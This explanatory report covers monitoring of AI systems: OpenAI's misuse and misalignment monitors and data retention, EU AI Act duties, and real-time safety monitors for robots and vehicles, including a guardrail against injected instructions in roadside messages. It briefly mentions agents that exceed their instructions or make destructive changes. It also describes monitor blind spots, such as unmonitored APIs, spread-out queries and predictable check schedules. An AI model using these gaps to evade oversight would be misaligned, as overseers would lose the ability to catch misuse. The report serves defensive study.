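When OpenAI released the agent, it was also building a trusted access programme for vetted customers. OpenAI considers a customer's safety practices, security and intended work before giving access. Approved researchers in fields such as biodefence get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system still blocks help with weapons. The exemption therefore changes which answers the monitor blocks, but the monitor still checks the customer's traffic.

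This lets the operator apply a strict threshold to the public without blocking people who have a good reason to ask. But it makes an approved account more valuable to an attacker, and OpenAI's threat analysis lists account takeover as an expected method. A researcher without an institution that can pass the vetting would still face the public threshold.

### Patterns that one exchange can't show

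Reading every exchange separately can miss an attacker whose questions all look like ordinary research. Suppose that one customer in a million is planning an attack, and that each of a series of questions is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate researcher. Each question doubles the odds that the customer is an attacker:

| Questions considered together | Probability that the customer is an attacker |
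|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a million |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in 2 |

A monitor that judges each exchange alone would find only a 2 in a million chance each of the 20 times, so it would have no reason to block any of them. In practice, the evidence would build up more slowly than in the table, because a researcher who asks one question about a virus is likely to ask related ones. Still, an account's history contains information that a single-exchange monitor can't get, however much it is improved.

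The operator has to keep that history to use it, and some business customers object. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a zero data retention option, which keeps customers' content out of the logs it uses to look for abuse. Real-time checks still apply to these customers, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing checks for them evaluate each interaction individually. Such checks can miss someone who probes the safeguards repeatedly, coordinates several accounts or disguises a threat as routine research.

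Anthropic decided in 2026 to require 30 days of data retention on its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which the company predicts the decision will be unpopular and could hurt its business. Anthropic nevertheless considers retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

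Thirty days may be too short for the slowest attacks. If an attacker spread the 20 questions evenly over four months, a 30-day record would contain only about five at a time. Those five would raise the probability to about 32 in a million, far too low to justify action. The company could keep its monitor's scores for longer than the text, which would preserve some of the evidence with less risk to customers' privacy.

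OpenAI chose another approach, called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the text stays on the customer's own servers or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The company was testing the system with early customers in August 2026 and planned to start rolling it out in September.

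The drawback is that OpenAI's staff can't read a flagged conversation to check whether the alarm was correct. A legitimate customer can clear up a mistake by sharing the conversation, but a customer who is the attacker has good reason not to. OpenAI would have to decide whether to act on the automated verdict alone, so false alarms matter more than they would if a person could read the conversation.

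Reviewing accounts works best alongside a check on every exchange. A reviewer who saw a random 5% of the 20 questions would see one on average, and would have no more information than the single-exchange monitor had. A lightweight monitor that scores every exchange can supply the history for all accounts, and the operator can reserve the resource-intensive review for accounts whose scores together look suspicious.

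### Monitoring agents that customers run

OpenAI also watches some outside customers' agents for misalignment. This monitor looks for an agent that misunderstands or exceeds its instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that coverage depends on which programming interface (API) the customer's software uses and whether OpenAI can link one request to the next:

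| How the software sends requests | Monitored | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with requests linked into a conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such links | Yes | No, but the customer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

The monitor doesn't cover the Chat Completions API, though other safety checks do. This gap matters less for misalignment than it would for misuse, because an agent doesn't choose the interface it runs on. A customer who wants the monitor can move to the Responses API. But if OpenAI relied on the same monitor to catch malicious customers, those customers could avoid it by using Chat Completions.

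Because the monitor is asynchronous, stopping the conversation prevents further steps but does not undo earlier ones. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. Even an alert of a successful pause means only that OpenAI registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the agent stopped.

A false alarm can also waste work, since OpenAI provides no general way to resume a stopped conversation. An agent halted near the end of a long task might have to start again. According to the guide, developers should not retry the blocked work automatically, and should have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

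According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's monitoring system for outside customers does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers, as its internal monitoring does. The software can notify the customer's security team, so the response time depends on how quickly that team acts. An alert may arrive without a reason, including when the customer uses zero data retention, and the team then has to work out the problem from its own records.

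By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings. This doesn't establish what share of requests it monitored, because a single unmonitored setting could carry little traffic or a lot.

### What European law requires

No general rule in the EU's AI Act requires a company to check every request for harm. The Act's main monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit:

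| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| Article 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, step in and stop it |
| Article 26 | Organisation using the system | Monitor it according to the developer's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
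| Article 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, in proportion to the risk |

Article 12 comes closest to requiring full coverage, but recording an event is different from judging whether it is harmful. A company could log all of a system's activity and review only a sample, if that were enough for effective oversight.

Article 14 does require a check on every result in one case. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. The rule concerns mistaken identity, but it shows that lawmakers were willing to require a blocking check on each result when they thought the harm justified it.

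The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, including when someone asks one for help with a weapon. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, or risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines since August 2026. The Act lets developers choose the safeguards.

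Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of cyberattacks. They are also expected to keep watching for risks after release. The code lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard but sets no sampling rate. A signatory that checked only 5% of exchanges would have to show that its other safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That would be hard for biological weapons if one account could collect all the answers an attacker needed.

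## Robots and vehicles: monitors that must finish before a deadline

A chat service can hold back an answer until a slow monitor finishes, and the user loses only time. A robot arm or a car, however, is already moving. Its controller repeatedly reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to the motors, and the time allowed for each round is called the control period. For an arm that carries out 10 actions a second, the control period is 100 milliseconds, and a monitor's verdict on an action is of little use once the arm has finished the action.

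Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to brake to a stop. If an obstacle appears 26 metres ahead, the car covers the spare metre in 50 milliseconds, so a monitor must raise the alarm within that time to prevent the collision.

### A budget without an average

Let P be the control period, C the longest time the controller can take and M the longest time the monitor can take. If the monitor runs after the controller, the budget is

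C + M ≤ P.

If the monitor runs in parallel on its own processor, M ≤ P is enough. Unlike the budget rule for chat services, this rule doesn't depend on the sampling rate, because sampling can reduce total computation but doesn't make each check faster. A 300-millisecond check on 1% of steps adds only 3 milliseconds to the average, but it misses a 100-millisecond deadline every time it runs.

C and M are worst-case execution times, the longest a program can take on given hardware with any permitted input. Engineers calculate an upper bound on each by analysing the paths through the program and the behaviour of the processor. The longest time seen in testing is weaker evidence, because testing may not have included the slowest case.

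A monitor's average running time is a poor guide to its worst case. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot's safety check, which takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, almost 150 times as long. Even the worst case uses less than 10% of the robot's control period.

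### What takes over when the monitor raises an alarm

A moving machine needs a safe way to carry on when the monitor raises an alarm or runs late. A common solution is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a capable controller that nobody can prove safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. The safe controller only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety, not finish the task.

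The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the machine. Engineers work out a region of attraction, the set of states (such as positions and headings) from which the safe controller is guaranteed to stabilise the machine. If the region they calculate is too large, the switch may come too late, but if it is too small, the safe controller takes over unnecessarily and the machine performs worse.

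Calculating the region while the machine runs fits the situation more closely, but the calculation may not finish within the control period. Jäger and colleagues do most of it in advance, so their check is very fast. They also describe earlier systems that verify each planned sequence of commands while running. These systems switch to a stored safe sequence if verification runs out of time, so a late verdict has the same effect as an alarm.

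As an alternative to switching, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also covers filters that change an unsafe command just enough to make it safe. This interferes less, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the filters can turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, which makes movement jerky and wears out the motors.

### VLA-Corrector: a check at every step

*VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The main model tested, π0.5, takes about 232 milliseconds to respond, more than two control periods of the robot arm. It therefore plans up to 50 actions at a time, and the robot carries them out without calling the model again. At 10 actions a second, 50 actions take five seconds, during which the model processes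 no new camera images. In simulation, planning only 10 actions at a time raised the success rate from 49% to about 64%, but needed four times as many calls to the model.

The monitor keeps looking at the camera while the robot carries out a plan. It uses the model's own vision component to turn each image into a list of numbers. A separate network with about 40 million parameters predicts how this list should change after an action, and the monitor compares the prediction with what happened:

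E = 1 − cos(predicted change, actual change).

The score E is 0 when the two changes point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The monitor compares E with the median of the last 15 scores. If the median is 0.10 and scores typically lie 0.02 from it, a score above 0.16 (three times that distance above the median) adds one to a counter, and a score below 0.14 (twice that distance) resets the counter to zero. When the counter reaches five, the software discards the rest of the plan and requests a new one from the model. One blurred image therefore can't interrupt the robot. A slow drift may not interrupt it either, because the median rises along with the score.

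On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, each check took 26.96 milliseconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 27.57 milliseconds. Image processing took most of that time. Because the check runs while the arm is moving, it delayed the controller by only 0.008 milliseconds, and none of the 500 measured steps missed the 100-millisecond deadline.

The response to a problem takes much longer than 0.008 milliseconds. Five high scores in a row span 400 milliseconds, which is the delay Pan and colleagues give for stopping an outdated plan. The model then takes another 243 milliseconds to make a new plan, so corrected actions begin about 0.65 seconds after the first high score. That is soon enough to reach for a cube that somebody has moved, but probably too late to avoid hitting a hand.

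Pan and colleagues judge the monitor mainly by how often the robot completes its task, which doesn't show what share of failures it detects. On the real arm, with 180 trials for each method, the success rate rose from 55.6% to 73.3%. The gain was largest, from 40% to 68.3%, when a person moved the object or the target during the task.

Better timing explains little of this gain, judging by a simulation with 2,500 trials per method. Replanning every 26 actions gave a success rate of 61.3%. Replanning when the monitor raised an alarm gave 62.4%, a difference within the margin of error, and used slightly more calls. The rate reached 67.1% only when the software also used the mismatch to steer the new plan back on course.

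VLA-Corrector is not a Simplex design either, because its fallback is the same model planning again. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the steering can't produce a recovery the model is incapable of. If the monitor ran late, the arm would presumably keep following the old plan.

### Foresight: a check for every plan

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, detect failures in longer tasks, such as stacking six cubes or cooking hot dogs in a simulated kitchen. Their detector uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot carries out its planned actions. A small second network takes the sequence of predictions so far and scores how likely the task is to fail. It learns from whole recordings labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. The alarm threshold varies during the task, and the team sets it using successful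 runs to limit the share that would trigger a false alarm.

Each check takes about 184 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200, another data-centre processor, and the world model accounts for over 99% of that time. SAFE, an earlier detector, adds less than a millisecond. It reads the internal states of the model that controls the robot, as an activation probe does in a language model. The table compares Foresight with the better of two SAFE versions on simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

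| | Foresight | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Added time per check | 184 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Balanced accuracy, tasks of about 250 steps | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy, tasks of about 1,500 steps | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Balanced accuracy, tasks of about 8,600 steps | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The advantage is clearest on the longest tasks, but the threshold used there was designed to allow false alarms in up to 20% of successful runs. The team chose this threshold, like the settings for the other detectors, because it gave the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic. On real robots, Foresight separated failures from successes better than the other detectors in three of four set-ups, although each set-up had only 44 to 120 recordings.

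In one simulated set-up, the robot carries out 16 steps before it plans again, and Foresight runs once per plan. Zhang, Lu and colleagues therefore compare Foresight's running time of 184 milliseconds with the time the robot takes for 16 steps. The check finishes in time if the robot takes no more than 87 steps a second. At 10 steps a second, 16 steps take 1.6 seconds, which is much longer than the check needs. At 100, they take 160 milliseconds, so the next plan would be due before the check finished.

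Even when the check fits in the time available, it can't start until there is a plan to read. If the robot waits for the check to finish before moving, it pauses for 184 milliseconds for every 1.6 seconds of movement, which makes the task about 11% longer. If it starts moving at once, the first action is over before the check finishes.

### Why a fixed schedule is not a random sample

Foresight checks every plan, whereas a random 1-in-16 sample would leave 15 out of 16 actions unexamined. With a check every 16 steps, a fault that begins at a random moment waits 8 steps on average for the next check, and never more than 16. If each step instead had a 1-in-16 chance of being checked, the average wait would be about 16 steps, and about 4.5% of faults would wait more than 48. Both methods run the same number of checks on average, but only the fixed schedule limits the longest wait, as a deadline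 requires.

If checks run on a fixed schedule and a gripper tends to lose its hold halfway through a plan, every such slip goes undetected for about half an interval, until the next check. Someone who wanted to interfere with the robot could also learn when the checks happen.

If a cup slips just after a check, a robot taking 10 steps a second may continue for 1.6 seconds before the next check, which takes another 0.18 seconds. A collision could begin and end in that time. The prediction can't help if a person reaches into the robot's path after the plan was made, because the earlier images wouldn't show it. In one of the real-robot tests, each plan lasted 100 steps, so a task of about 1,150 steps had only 12 checks.

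SAFE is a thousand times faster, but using it would not shorten the gap, because the internal states it reads exist only when the robot's model makes a plan. To notice a slip sooner, the robot must plan more often or have a monitor like VLA-Corrector's, which checks new images while a plan is under way. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that Foresight's world model may require too much computation for tasks that need fast reactions.

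### Guarded-V2X: filtering messages at the roadside

Vehicles exchange messages with roadside units, which send warnings about hazards and traffic. Researchers are testing language models that summarise these messages or advise operators. A digital signature can prove who sent a message, but not that its text is free of instructions meant to mislead the model. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) describes Guarded-V2X, a blocking monitor for this problem.

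Fixed rules first screen each message for suspicious phrases and encodings, and a classifier with 110 million parameters scores what remains. A language model with 13 billion parameters then proposes an action, using only signed reference documents and a strict output format. Finally, several judges vote on the proposal. They receive only fields such as the action's type and risk score, so an attacker's text never reaches them.

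In a simulation on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, the p95 for all these stages was 118 milliseconds, against a limit of 150. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless messages and missed 2.0% of malicious ones. The full system accepted none of 500 attacks, each spread over two messages. This result is hard to interpret because the study gives conflicting figures for models without the guardrail. In one place, each model accepted 3 of the 500 attacks, and the difference from 0 could easily be chance. Elsewhere, one of those models, GPT-4.5-Turbo, accepted about a third of the attacks, and that difference would be too large to be chance.

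The 118 milliseconds cover the four stages but apparently not the network, where the simulated round trip averaged 50 milliseconds. If a message also had to make that trip, the total would be about 168 milliseconds, over the limit. Dewangan and Msahli also report a p95 of 4.10 seconds for a set-up in which a large central model writes the response. They count that time separately, but anyone waiting for the response would have to wait for both.

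The guardrail is not meant for braking or collision avoidance, which have much tighter deadlines. A late warning about roadworks is still somewhat useful, so a latency percentile is a more reasonable measure here than it would be for a control loop.

### What the timing evidence supports

If 95% of checks finish within 118 milliseconds, the other 5% could take 119 milliseconds or ten seconds. Anywhere from 0% to 5% of checks could therefore miss the 150-millisecond deadline. At 10 messages a second, a 5% miss rate would mean a late verdict every two seconds on average. For a hard deadline, the useful figures are how often the monitor missed it and the longest time a check took.

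VLA-Corrector's 500 steps without a miss are better evidence, but they cover only 50 seconds of operation. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.6%, or one miss every 17 seconds. To show with 95% confidence that misses are rarer than one an hour, the arm would have to run for three hours without any, and to show that they are rarer than one a year, it would have to run for three years.

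Those figures depend on misses being independent, but real delays tend to cluster, for example when a processor overheats or another program starts using it. A 50-second test is unlikely to include either. The 500 timings may not come from the arm, because Pan and colleagues give exactly the same average and p95 for 500 observations from a simulator. They probably compared the simulator's timings with the arm's control period. Foresight's evidence is weaker still, since its 184 milliseconds is an average over 100 runs, with no maximum given.

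### What a safety standard would ask for

Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers estimate the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before it may cause a dangerous event. The vehicle must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval. The same condition applied to OpenAI's agents, where the response time had to be shorter than the time to lasting damage. For VLA-Corrector, the figure to compare with the interval would be at least the 0.65 seconds, not the 27 milliseconds or the 0.008.

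The aircraft software standard DO-178C calls for developers to estimate the worst-case execution time, which is difficult on the processors used in all three studies. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), ten runs of one neural network on an Nvidia processor took between 16 and 54 milliseconds, although the program had no branches that could vary. The differences came from the hardware, and because Nvidia doesn't disclose its inner workings, nobody outside the company can prove an upper limit. *DARIS* (2025) describes a scheduler that uses the longest recent execution time instead. This works for tasks that can tolerate an occasional missed deadline, but the next run could always take longer.

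Small networks can be guaranteed to meet a deadline. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a model car whose controller, like the robot arm's, must produce a command every 100 milliseconds. Timing analysis showed that the controller would always finish within 82.83 milliseconds. That is three times VLA-Corrector's average, but a guaranteed maximum would be stronger evidence in a safety case than an average. The guarantee depended on using a simpler form of arithmetic, because the analysis could not guarantee the deadline with ordinary floating-point numbers.

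This kind of analysis cannot yet handle networks nearly as large as Foresight's world model. Regulators and industry bodies are still working out how to certify learned components. According to *GURU* (2026), European and American aviation authorities have issued guidance, and a joint process standard is in development.

Until then, a designer can leave the learned monitor out of the safety argument. A simple timer starts the safe controller whenever a verdict is late, and a second monitor, small enough to analyse, does the same when the machine nears the edge of its safe region. The designer then has to prove worst-case times only for the timer, the small monitor and the safe controller. The learned monitor's latency percentiles still determine how often the machine stops unnecessarily. If 0.6% of verdicts were late and each late verdict stopped the arm, the arm would stop every 17 seconds,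 and its owner would soon want to disable the timer.
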